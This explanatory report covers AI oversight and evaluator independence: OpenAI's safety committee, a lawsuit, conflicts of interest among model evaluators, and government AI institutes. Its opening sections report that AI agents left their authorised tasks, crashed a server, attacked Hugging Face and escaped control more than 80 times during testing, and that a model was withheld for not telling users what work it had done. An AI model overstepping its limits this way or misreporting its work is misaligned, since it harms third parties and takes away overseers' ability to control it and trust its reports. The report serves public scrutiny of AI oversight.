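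- **12 May:** AI agents began communicating on an internal message board. Staff noticed that month but did not grasp its significance.
- **27 June:** Responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations after patching the server.

The attack followed within days. Public evidence doesn't show whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

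OpenAI then made several costly decisions that look like uses of stop power. It paused some model development for two weeks in the summer, as Gulf News reports, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In late September it temporarily halted training of some of its most advanced models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what work it had done.

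These reports attribute the decisions to the company, and CBS News does not mention the committee. The committee may have demanded the pauses, approved them after management proposed them, or had no part in them. Kolter's testimony cannot show which of these happened because he gave it in May. The decisions are evidence that someone at OpenAI could put safety ahead of the schedule, but they should not count as successes for the committee without more evidence.

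The release of GPT-6 Astra raises a similar uncertainty. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had said it would update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI made the announcement before completing the update, though it had promised in August to revise the framework and had adopted extra safeguards for Astra.

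Anyone reviewing Astra therefore had no finished standard to compare those safeguards with. The committee could still ask for more than the framework required, but its members were part-time and it had no known staff of its own, so it would probably have relied heavily on the company's judgement of what was enough.

### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the company and the Foundation. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first state lawsuit over the AI-driven cyberattacks. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during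 testing.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied to the lawsuit that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

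California's suit against OpenAI makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Neither is a claim that OpenAI broke the 2025 undertakings, and those undertakings do not determine either side's rights in other litigation. California could therefore win without proving that the committee had failed.

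The case could still affect the committee. California wants a court order to make OpenAI develop and test its models safely, and the committee's own power to stop work is least clear for testing. If the case reaches trial, evidence about earlier escapes may also show what the company told the Foundation's directors. The state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, although the company had promised in 2025 to give the attorney general's office timely information about its operations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

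That month, four nonprofits filed a separate suit against OpenAI, the Foundation and four other developers (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, co-wrote Not For Private Gain's review. Much of the published criticism of the committee therefore comes from a lawyer for one side in a related court case, which is a reason to weigh the review's evidence separately from its conclusions.

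### Where outside assessors take their disputes

The committee now also has a role in OpenAI's new agreements with outside assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains how this works for the nonprofit research laboratory, one of the four groups listed in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce staff plan to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026, checking whether the company's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception.

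If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions, it first approaches its contact at the company. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and the committee and, if that does not help, to the committee directly. The committee receives the complete findings, even if OpenAI removes some of them from the public report.

Suppose Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's tests misses a third of the deceptive answers from an unreleased model. It asks for more training records to find out why, and OpenAI refuses. Transluce can report the refusal to the committee and to the public. It cannot publish the test result, because the agreement rules out publishing results on models that exist only inside OpenAI. The committee would still read the result and could insist on a better test before the model's release.

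This gives the committee evidence that does not come from the company's own staff. OpenAI still approves which Transluce employees take part and decides what they can see, which limits what reaches the committee. Transluce's announcement mentions no deadline for the committee to respond or duty to publish its reasons. Whether the committee could order OpenAI to hand over the records probably depends on the unpublished contract behind its approval right.

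### Two ways around a reviewer

The joint board and the Foundation's committee have different weaknesses.

| | Deployment Safety Board | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who it belongs to | Microsoft and OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Main power | To review models before release or use in a product | To require safeguards or halt a release |
| Main weakness | Microsoft could deploy a model in Bing without clearance | It depends on the company to learn what is happening |
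| Source of information | Records from the two companies' teams | The company, and Transluce from December 2026 |
| Who can back it up | The two partners | The Foundation, which can replace company directors, and the attorneys general |

The joint board may have had all the information it needed about GPT-4. According to The New Yorker, OpenAI knew enough to advise against the India test. But the board had no way to make Microsoft wait. OpenAI could perhaps have given it one by withholding new models until the board had cleared them, but that would have meant confronting a partner whose computers OpenAI relied on.

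The committee has much stronger legal backing, but it can act only on problems it hears about. Even a company that hides nothing can't report a problem it hasn't noticed. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and realised it only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. A committee that received every report on the same day as OpenAI's managers would still have learned about the attack too late to stop it.

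## What happens when an evaluator is owned by, or tied to, a company with a stake in the results?

Microsoft and OpenAI each knew whom they were dealing with when they set up their joint board. But a company that shows an outside evaluator its unreleased models, or builds its testing around the evaluator's tools, may later learn that a rival has bought the evaluator. In 2025 Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI, which sells training data and tests models. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a testing tool, and Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face.

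A company can also have strong influence over an evaluation without owning the evaluator. OpenAI paid for and owned the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the nonprofit Epoch AI. Accenture evaluates Anthropic's models and earns money by helping businesses use them.

Ties like these could do four kinds of harm. Confidential data may leak to the interested company, results may be biased in its favour, and its rivals may lose access to the evaluator's services. People may also stop trusting the evaluator, even if nobody can show that its results are biased. The five cases below are described as they stood in late November 2026.

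| Case | Leaked data | Biased results | Withdrawn service | Lost trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI and Meta | Feared | Feared | Not documented; clients left by choice | Documented |
| FrontierMath and OpenAI | No leak known; OpenAI had most answers by contract | Feared | Not documented | Documented |
| Promptfoo and OpenAI | Feared | Feared | Feared | Feared |
| Hugging Face and Nvidia | Feared | Feared | Feared | Feared |
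| Accenture and Anthropic | Feared | Feared | Feared | Documented, among critics |

### Scale AI loses customers to Meta's investment

Scale AI pays large numbers of people to write and grade the examples that developers use to train models. Scale can learn a lot about a developer's plans from this work. For example, an order for 10,000 graded answers on tax law shows what the next model is supposed to be good at. Scale also has a research group, the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab (SEAL), which builds tests and ranks models from different companies.

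In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, chose Scale AI as an outside evaluator. Scale said the two would develop tests together, and that developers of any size could then have Scale test their models. Testing would be voluntary, and developers could decide whether to share the results with government institutes around the world. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities.

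Scale already had a conflict of interest. If its tests showed that a model was bad at chemistry, it could sell the developer data to improve it. Scale promoted the tests partly as a way for developers to improve their models' performance before release.

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, was planning to leave. Google had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. According to Reuters, Scale's customers worried that Meta would learn about their research priorities, and Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back. OpenAI ended its work with Scale too, but it had been reducing that work for months, so Meta was not the only reason.

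Scale replied that it was still independent and would protect its customers' data. Meta reportedly held nonvoting shares, which limited its power to give Scale orders. But customers were worried about what Meta might find out, and nonvoting shares do little to prevent that when a Meta executive sits on Scale's board.

Nobody has shown that Scale passed a customer's secrets to Meta. Business Insider found that Scale had left confidential documents from its projects for Meta, Google and xAI open to anyone with the link. Scale said it would investigate, and it turned off public sharing. This security failure exposed Meta's projects as well as its rivals' and did not result from Meta's investment.

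Scale's evaluation lab, SEAL, kept operating, but Summer Yue, the research director who had spoken for it when Scale announced the government agreement, moved to Meta. In July 2025, Scale cut about 14% of its staff, which its interim chief executive blamed on expanding too quickly. That September, SEAL published SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult programming test. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended it as a replacement for an older test it no longer considered reliable.

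OpenAI stopped buying Scale's data but was willing to use its test. A developer can run a published test on its own machines without telling Scale anything about its plans, and it can read the questions and complain if they seem unfair. Scale's government role required more trust, because developers would have to let Scale test their models before release. It is unclear how much testing took place under that agreement. If rivals avoid an evaluator for fear of leaks, a government that relies on that evaluator won't get test results for their models either.

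### OpenAI owns the questions in FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of new problems written by mathematicians. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days, and the best models could solve fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch revised its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support for the project.

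Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six of the contributing mathematicians had told her they were unaware that OpenAI would have exclusive access to the problems. Most were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch then explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the questions and solutions. Epoch was still preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would see only the questions, although Besiroglu had earlier described a held-out set as though it already existed.

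OpenAI had also verbally promised not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

Epoch published that test in April 2025, after OpenAI released o3 to the public. It found a score of about 10%. Epoch gave several possible reasons for the gap:

- OpenAI may have let the model do more computing on each problem.
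- OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run code and make several attempts.
- OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

The different problem sets probably don't fully explain the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers, and 10% on 290 is 29. If Epoch's larger set still contained the original 180, the public model solved fewer problems in total despite having 110 more to try. The rest of the difference must come from the model or from how each side ran it.

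There is evidence for both explanations. OpenAI had said in December that its high score came from very heavy computing, and its chart also showed a lower score close to the one Epoch later found. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had since optimised the public version of o3 for speed and everyday use. The headline score therefore made the product people could buy look better than it was, but this is not evidence that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

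A later result on Tier 4, a harder group of problems that Epoch had added, gives a more direct check. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch used for scoring in early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 that Epoch had held back (50%). A model that had memorised the solutions should have done better on the 28. The result counts against the most serious suspicion, although the two groups may differ in difficulty and GPT-5.2 Pro is a different model from o3.

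Epoch lost trust over the episode, even though nobody has proved that a score was biased. Contributors learned the terms only after doing the work, and readers first saw o3's score without knowing who owned the test. Epoch could have avoided much of this by refusing a contract that kept the funder's identity secret. The held-back problems then let Epoch investigate cheating without relying on OpenAI's promise.

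FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, is no longer useful for telling the best models apart. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch released a new version in June 2026 after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which is another reason to treat the old scores cautiously. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to measure further progress.

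### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

A company that wants to put a chatbot on its website can use Promptfoo to send the same questions to several developers' models and compare the answers. The tool can also generate attacks, such as attempts to make the chatbot reveal customers' details. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying the company that makes Promptfoo, mainly to add security testing to its platform for business agents. The two companies said Promptfoo would remain open source, meaning anyone could read, copy and change the code.

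Many of Promptfoo's users also buy from OpenAI's competitors. These users could now worry that OpenAI would see which models they were considering and where its rivals' models failed. Anthropic, one of those competitors, had used the tool in a free course on testing prompts.

How much OpenAI could see depends on how people use Promptfoo. Users can run the tool on their own computers and keep the results there. But some of its automatic attacks rely on Promptfoo's servers unless the user turns this off, and customers of its paid services may share more. No leak to OpenAI is publicly known.

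Biased results could come from the tool's default settings. When a question has no single right answer, Promptfoo can use a language model to grade the reply, and its usual default was already an OpenAI model before the purchase. A grader may give higher scores to answers written in its own style, which could help OpenAI in a close comparison without anyone intending it. Users can choose another grader, but many people never change a default. A simple check would be to see whether grading the same replies with models from two other developers changes the ranking.

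OpenAI could also support its own new features before its rivals', which would be a mild form of withdrawn service. Users have some protection because the tool's code is open source, so another group could copy it and maintain its own version. That group would have to keep adding new attacks, since attackers change their methods and a copy from March 2026 would soon be out of date. Copying an evaluator like Scale would be much harder, because its value lies in its staff and private data.

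### Nvidia buys Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish AI models and the data used to train and test them. It also makes software for running tests. A university group might download a model, a set of questions and the scoring program, all from the site. Few evaluators of openly available models could easily do without the site.

Nvidia makes most of the chips used for advanced AI. On 3 September 2026 it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the platform open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*. Nvidia was already an investor, but so were rival chipmakers AMD and Intel, as well as Google and Amazon. Any one of them would have had difficulty running the platform in its own favour while competitors also held shares, whereas a single owner has fewer people who can object.

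In October, CNA reported that Anthropic was in talks with Hugging Face about Hugging Face becoming an outside evaluator. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips. An evaluation that delayed a Claude model could therefore hurt Nvidia's investment and, if the delay were long, its sales.

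This resembles the Moody's case, in which an evaluator's large shareholders also owned parts of the companies it rated. Any bias could also work against Anthropic, because Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and publishes its own models. A reader of a harsh report on Claude might wonder whether those interests influenced it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also taken a side in the policy debate. At a conference in September, he placed responsibility on individual companies, saying they should not release a product if they lacked confidence in its safety. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* contrasts this with calls from Anthropic and others to slow the whole field down. An evaluator inside Nvidia could still reach its own conclusions, but its staff would know Huang's position.

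These harms are only possibilities. The talks may not lead to an evaluator role, and there is no public evidence that Nvidia has interfered with the platform or looked at private files. Confidentiality was already a concern before the purchase because of July's attack by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic would need to know how well the systems holding its data are protected from outsiders and what Nvidia's managers could see.

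Nvidia's promise of openness mainly addresses the risk that it will cut off service. Nvidia could keep the promise by letting everyone, including users of AMD's chips, publish and download models on the same terms. It could still see who downloads what and choose which tests the site promotes. An evaluator role would need separate rules to keep Anthropic's information and the evaluator's draft findings from Nvidia.

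### Accenture evaluates a business partner

Accenture had been working with Anthropic for nine months before the two announced their evaluation partnership in September 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that they set up a joint business group in December 2025. Accenture promised to train 30,000 consultants to help its customers use Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Anthropic said the companies would also jointly fund a centre to design new products around its models.

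Accenture has further commercial ties to Anthropic. It sells Cyber.AI, a security product that the two companies launched together. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Suppose a tester at Faculty, the Accenture business leading the evaluations, finds that Claude Code sometimes ignores limits on which files it may change. Anthropic would have to fix the flaw. Accenture would have to explain it to customers and perhaps tell thousands of its programmers to stop using the tool. Accenture's sales staff would have good reason to hope for mild wording, though the tester may still report the problem. Rzeczpospolita's *Firma, która kontroluje Anthopic, jest od niego podwójnie zależna* calls this a double dependence, because Anthropic pays the evaluator and also works with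 its owner.

The two businesses may also share a senior manager. Marc Warner, who founded Faculty, is now Accenture's chief technology officer, according to HFS Research's *Stress-test Accenture's end-to-end AI story before it lands on your shortlist*. Reuters still described him in October as Faculty's chief executive. If he holds both posts, his own job would span both sides of any strict separation between the people who test Claude and the people who sell it.

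Some facts reduce the concern. Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, so it can sell another developer's models if Claude does badly. The evaluation agreement also allows Accenture to evaluate other developers and Anthropic to hire other evaluators. Money from Anthropic is probably a small part of Accenture's income. If Anthropic spent $1 billion over five years and all of it went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's yearly revenue of roughly $70 billion, far below the usual warning level of 10% or 15%. Anthropic's money could still be a large part of Faculty's income, and Faculty's managers will decide what the reports contain.

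Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial work as an advantage, because a company that installs AI for many businesses knows how people use it in practice. That is plausible, since a laboratory researcher may never have seen what happens when a bank gives an AI agent access to a badly organised filing system. Anthropic also says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that in June Anthropic proposed pooled or government funding for evaluators. That funding would replace only the evaluation fee, so Accenture would still make money from selling Claude.

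Anthropic's published standard makes the choice harder to defend. In October, Anthropic said evaluators should own no shares in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A company that Anthropic pays and that has built products on Claude does not clearly meet that standard.

By mid-October, the partnership was still at an early stage and Faculty had published no findings from inside Anthropic, so there was nothing to check for bias. Warner told Reuters that "evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, explains that Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports from evaluators it had not worked with before. If this applies to Faculty, readers will have to consider both Accenture's interests and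 Anthropic's power over the text.

Anthropic and OpenAI also fear that embedded staff could carry secrets to a rival, and Accenture intends to work for several developers. According to Reuters' sources, the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban might be manageable if it applied only to individuals, but if it applied to whole firms, the first developer to hire a good evaluator would prevent the others from using it.

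### The evaluators' letter

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter does not name Accenture, but it appears to rule the partnership out. Its first condition is that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, have "other significant commercial business" with it, or make payment depend on its findings. More than 100 people signed at first, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and over 200 had signed by October.

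The condition does not forbid a developer from paying for an evaluation, so Anthropic's direct funding of Accenture could be acceptable if the payment did not depend on the results. Accenture's separate business of selling and using Claude causes the difficulty. The letter sets no threshold for "significant", and the answer could depend on whether one counts Accenture's total revenue, Faculty's income or the number of Accenture staff who use Claude every day. The letter also refers only to business with frontier AI companies, which it does not define. If Nvidia counts as one, its purchase of Hugging Face would break the rule on ownership. If Nvidia does not count, an evaluator could belong to a major investor in Anthropic and still pass that part of the test.

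Some signatories have an interest in who gets hired for evaluation work. Three senior staff members of Transluce signed, and Transluce later agreed to embed evaluators at OpenAI. A rule against commercial ties would remove a very large competitor for such work, though this does not make the rule wrong.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the broader criticism that many of the Forum's 12 member organisations share staff, board members and donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and evidence to do the most good and has funded much research on AI risk. For example, Rajiv Dattani is on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

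Bak-Coleman dismisses claims that AI is about to destroy humanity, so he also has a position in this argument. The connections he lists are public facts, but they do not prove that any evaluation was biased. They suggest that the letter's bans are easier for its authors to satisfy than for a consulting firm, because the letter bans significant business ties outright but covers shared donors and former jobs only under a general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.

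The signatories also want each company to embed several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This could help with both kinds of tie. If Faculty's findings on Claude were regularly milder than a nonprofit's, readers would have a reason to ask why. That comparison would be difficult now because, according to CNA, Faculty has less access than METR and weaker rights to publish.

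## What happens when a government owns the evaluator?

A rival AI company cannot buy into a government institute the way Meta bought into Scale AI, and the institute earns nothing from the models it tests. But ministers can change its purpose by making an announcement, as Britain's technology secretary and the US commerce secretary both did in 2025.

State institutes also have several kinds of client. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, explains that ministries get early warning of new dangers, AI companies get advice on where their safeguards are weak, and the public gets a check on what companies claim about their own models.

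These clients may want different things from the same finding. Testers might discover, for example, that an unreleased model can guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. Security officials may want to keep the finding secret, but the company needs the exact prompts to fix the model, and the public needs to know something about the finding to judge the release. The institute said it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might affect national security. It also has reason to hide its methods from the companies, which could train a model to pass a test they had seen.

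The companies control much of what the testers need. The institute wants a version of the model without its safeguards, the ability to retrain the model, and regular talks with the engineers who know it best. It also needs time, because automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and a report, and a thorough attack by experts can take several weeks. If a company allows ten days, the quick tests may turn up a warning sign with no time left for the slower tests that would explain it.

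To save time, the institute designs its tests, gets them approved and outlines its report before it receives a model. This also partly protects it from pressure, because anyone who wants a different method after seeing a bad result has to explain why the approved one was wrong.

### From safety to security in Britain

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in the UK, gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute would not regulate companies or decide whether they could release a model. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out its new focus.

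| Subject | Plan of November 2023 | Focus from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Included, with closer ties to defence and security agencies |
| Crime | Included as a form of misuse | A new team working with the Home Office |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | No longer a focus |
| Loss of human control | Included | Included |

Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. In a written statement ten days later, he said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test. But the institute had already stopped mentioning them in its account of its first year, written before the renaming. It described work on whether models could manipulate people's beliefs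 or give them unsafe advice, and said it had begun to consider criminal misuse. Kyle was therefore partly right, because the institute had started to narrow its work before he announced the change.

Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with bias in other ways, such as a programme that supported methods for reducing it. That programme might produce useful tools, but it did not commit the government to testing each new frontier model for bias.

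The closer ties to defence drew criticism too. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* saw them as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security, where flaws in these systems could themselves be dangerous. An institute that works with the armed forces may learn more about real threats, but one of its most important clients may also be keen to use the models it is testing.

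On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to improve public services and help the economy grow. It wanted similar agreements with other leading AI companies. As far as the announcement shows, the evaluator had no part in negotiating these deals, but its owner now wanted help from companies whose models the evaluator tested.

### What the British institute tested afterwards

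In December 2025 the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of testing that began well before the renaming. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025. The institute could make that comparison because it had kept testing the same skill. The report also covered chemistry, biology and the strength of companies' safeguards. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* adds that the institute found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy in tightly controlled experiments.

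This is good evidence that the main technical work survived the name change. None of the findings the government highlighted concerned bias, which fits the narrower focus. The published figures don't include how many days the institute spent on each subject before and after February 2025, so they can't show whether it moved staff between subjects.

The institute's owner changed again in July 2026, when Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up the science and technology department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government's work. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that redistributing the old department's responsibilities would create uncertainty and a loss of focus. The institute still had far more money than its American counterpart. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham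 warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American budget at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million for Britain.

The institute is one of the best-funded evaluators in the world, but money did not guarantee it access to leading models. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* relays a Financial Times report from September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Anthropic had promised in February 2025 to continue working with it. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The Trump administration lifted its block on sending American models to the institute that autumn, so Anthropic may not have had a free choice.

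That November the institute gave Burnham its most alarming public assessment so far. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, it said it was highly uncertain but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Despite the emphasis on security, the institute had still studied loss of control and reported its concerns to the government that owns it.

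### The American institute gets new duties

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the U.S. AI Safety Institute as an office in the Department of Commerce that studied the risks of AI and gave guidance on reducing them. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The renamed center remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency.

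The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept several familiar tasks for the centre. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also compare American models with those of adversaries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems, and be the industry's main government contact for testing.

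Another new duty was to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This duty could conflict with the centre's testing work. If its testers find a severe flaw in an American model, a foreign regulator could cite the finding as a reason to restrict that model, which would weaken the case their colleagues have to make against such regulation.

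Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group, presented the change as a new name for the same core mission. Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and found the announcement's language somewhat contradictory because Lutnick promised to uphold national security standards while also saying that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Both readings have some support, since the tests for cyber and weapons risks officially continued, but the centre's duties to industry and to American competitiveness became much more prominent. The announcement also did not mention loss of human control, which Kyle had explicitly kept in the British institute's work.

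There are some signs of a change in practice. The American institute helped lead the first joint test by an international network of state evaluators in November 2024. It had only a minor recorded role in the second test, in February 2025, and took no part in the third that July. Its role had shrunk by February, after Donald Trump returned to office but four months before the institute was renamed. The evidence for the February role is weak, however, because the published report contains little about it.

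The institute had also chosen Scale AI as an outside evaluator in February 2025, so its work would include more than its own tests. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget of about $10 million a year limits how many models it can examine closely, but that figure alone doesn't show whether either renaming reduced its funding.

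### Who controls a joint test

When governments evaluate a model together, each can put its name to the result, but they may not have equal control over the work. Adan and colleagues studied this with a framework of four dimensions:

- **Power:** who holds design authority over the test, and who holds infrastructure authority over the resources it needs.
- **Access:** on what terms evaluators can use those resources, for how long, and whether they run the model themselves or work on someone else's results.
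- **Adequacy:** whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the place where people will use the system.
- **Independence:** whether the evaluators can choose their targets, publish, repeat the test and continue their work without needing anyone's approval.

They first applied it to African projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They examined 47 of more than 200 possible sources in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project separately, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

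| Pattern | Who held control | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders controlled the resources and most or all of the design | 4 | None or minimal in two; not assessed in two |
| Dependent innovation | African teams led the design but did not control the resources | 5 | Partial in three; the other two ran no models |
| Constrained independence | African teams led the design and controlled some or all of the resources | 3 | High in two; partial in one |

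Uhura, a project of the African research community Masakhane, is a clear case of dependent innovation. It translated tests of scientific knowledge and truthfulness into six African languages and published its own results. But it ran the tests through the online services of OpenAI and Anthropic, partly on free credits from OpenAI, and the companies could have ended that access. Sunbird AI in Uganda had more control. It used a grant to pay for about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips, designed its own study of speech recognition and released its models openly.

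Expensive machines were not always the obstacle. A Spanish team used one ordinary graphics card to develop and test a system for reading ultrasound scans, including scans from hospitals in five African countries. African clinicians and researchers were credited as co-authors for collecting images, but had no documented part in designing or analysing the evaluation.

Adan and colleagues then coded the ten members of the international network to see whether the same division appeared among mostly rich countries. The network's pilot in November 2024 tested one openly available model. Its February 2025 exercise covered ten languages and cybersecurity, and its July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. The table counts only exercises in which an institute had a recorded role.

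| Institute | Led all or part | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | None | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| France | None | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| South Korea | None | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | None | None | 1 of 2 |
| Kenya | None | 1 of 2 | None |
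| Canada | None | None | None |

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya, the only African member, gained influence over the content of the tests but not control over how they were run. In February 2025 its staff assessed answers in Kiswahili. By July they had built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them under its own rules. Nothing in the published record gave Kenya the right to rerun a test if it doubted a score.

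Canada's position was similar. It translated material and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi, but has no documented runs in any exercise. Canada is a rich country, so lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. It may have volunteered for the language work, or the leads may have left it little else to do, but the reports do not show which.

### How much the coding can prove

The study's main finding, that design authority alone never brought more than partial independence, follows partly from its definitions, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. They called a team partly independent if it controlled design and publication but relied on infrastructure that someone else could withdraw, so a team with design authority alone could hardly have received a higher rating. The cases are better evidence that evaluators end up in this position than of how much it harms their findings.

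Sunbird rated highly partly because the researchers counted a grant as the evaluator's own resource, since the funder could not withdraw it at will during the funded period. Sunbird needs another grant to continue, so someone more worried about long-term funding might have rated it lower.

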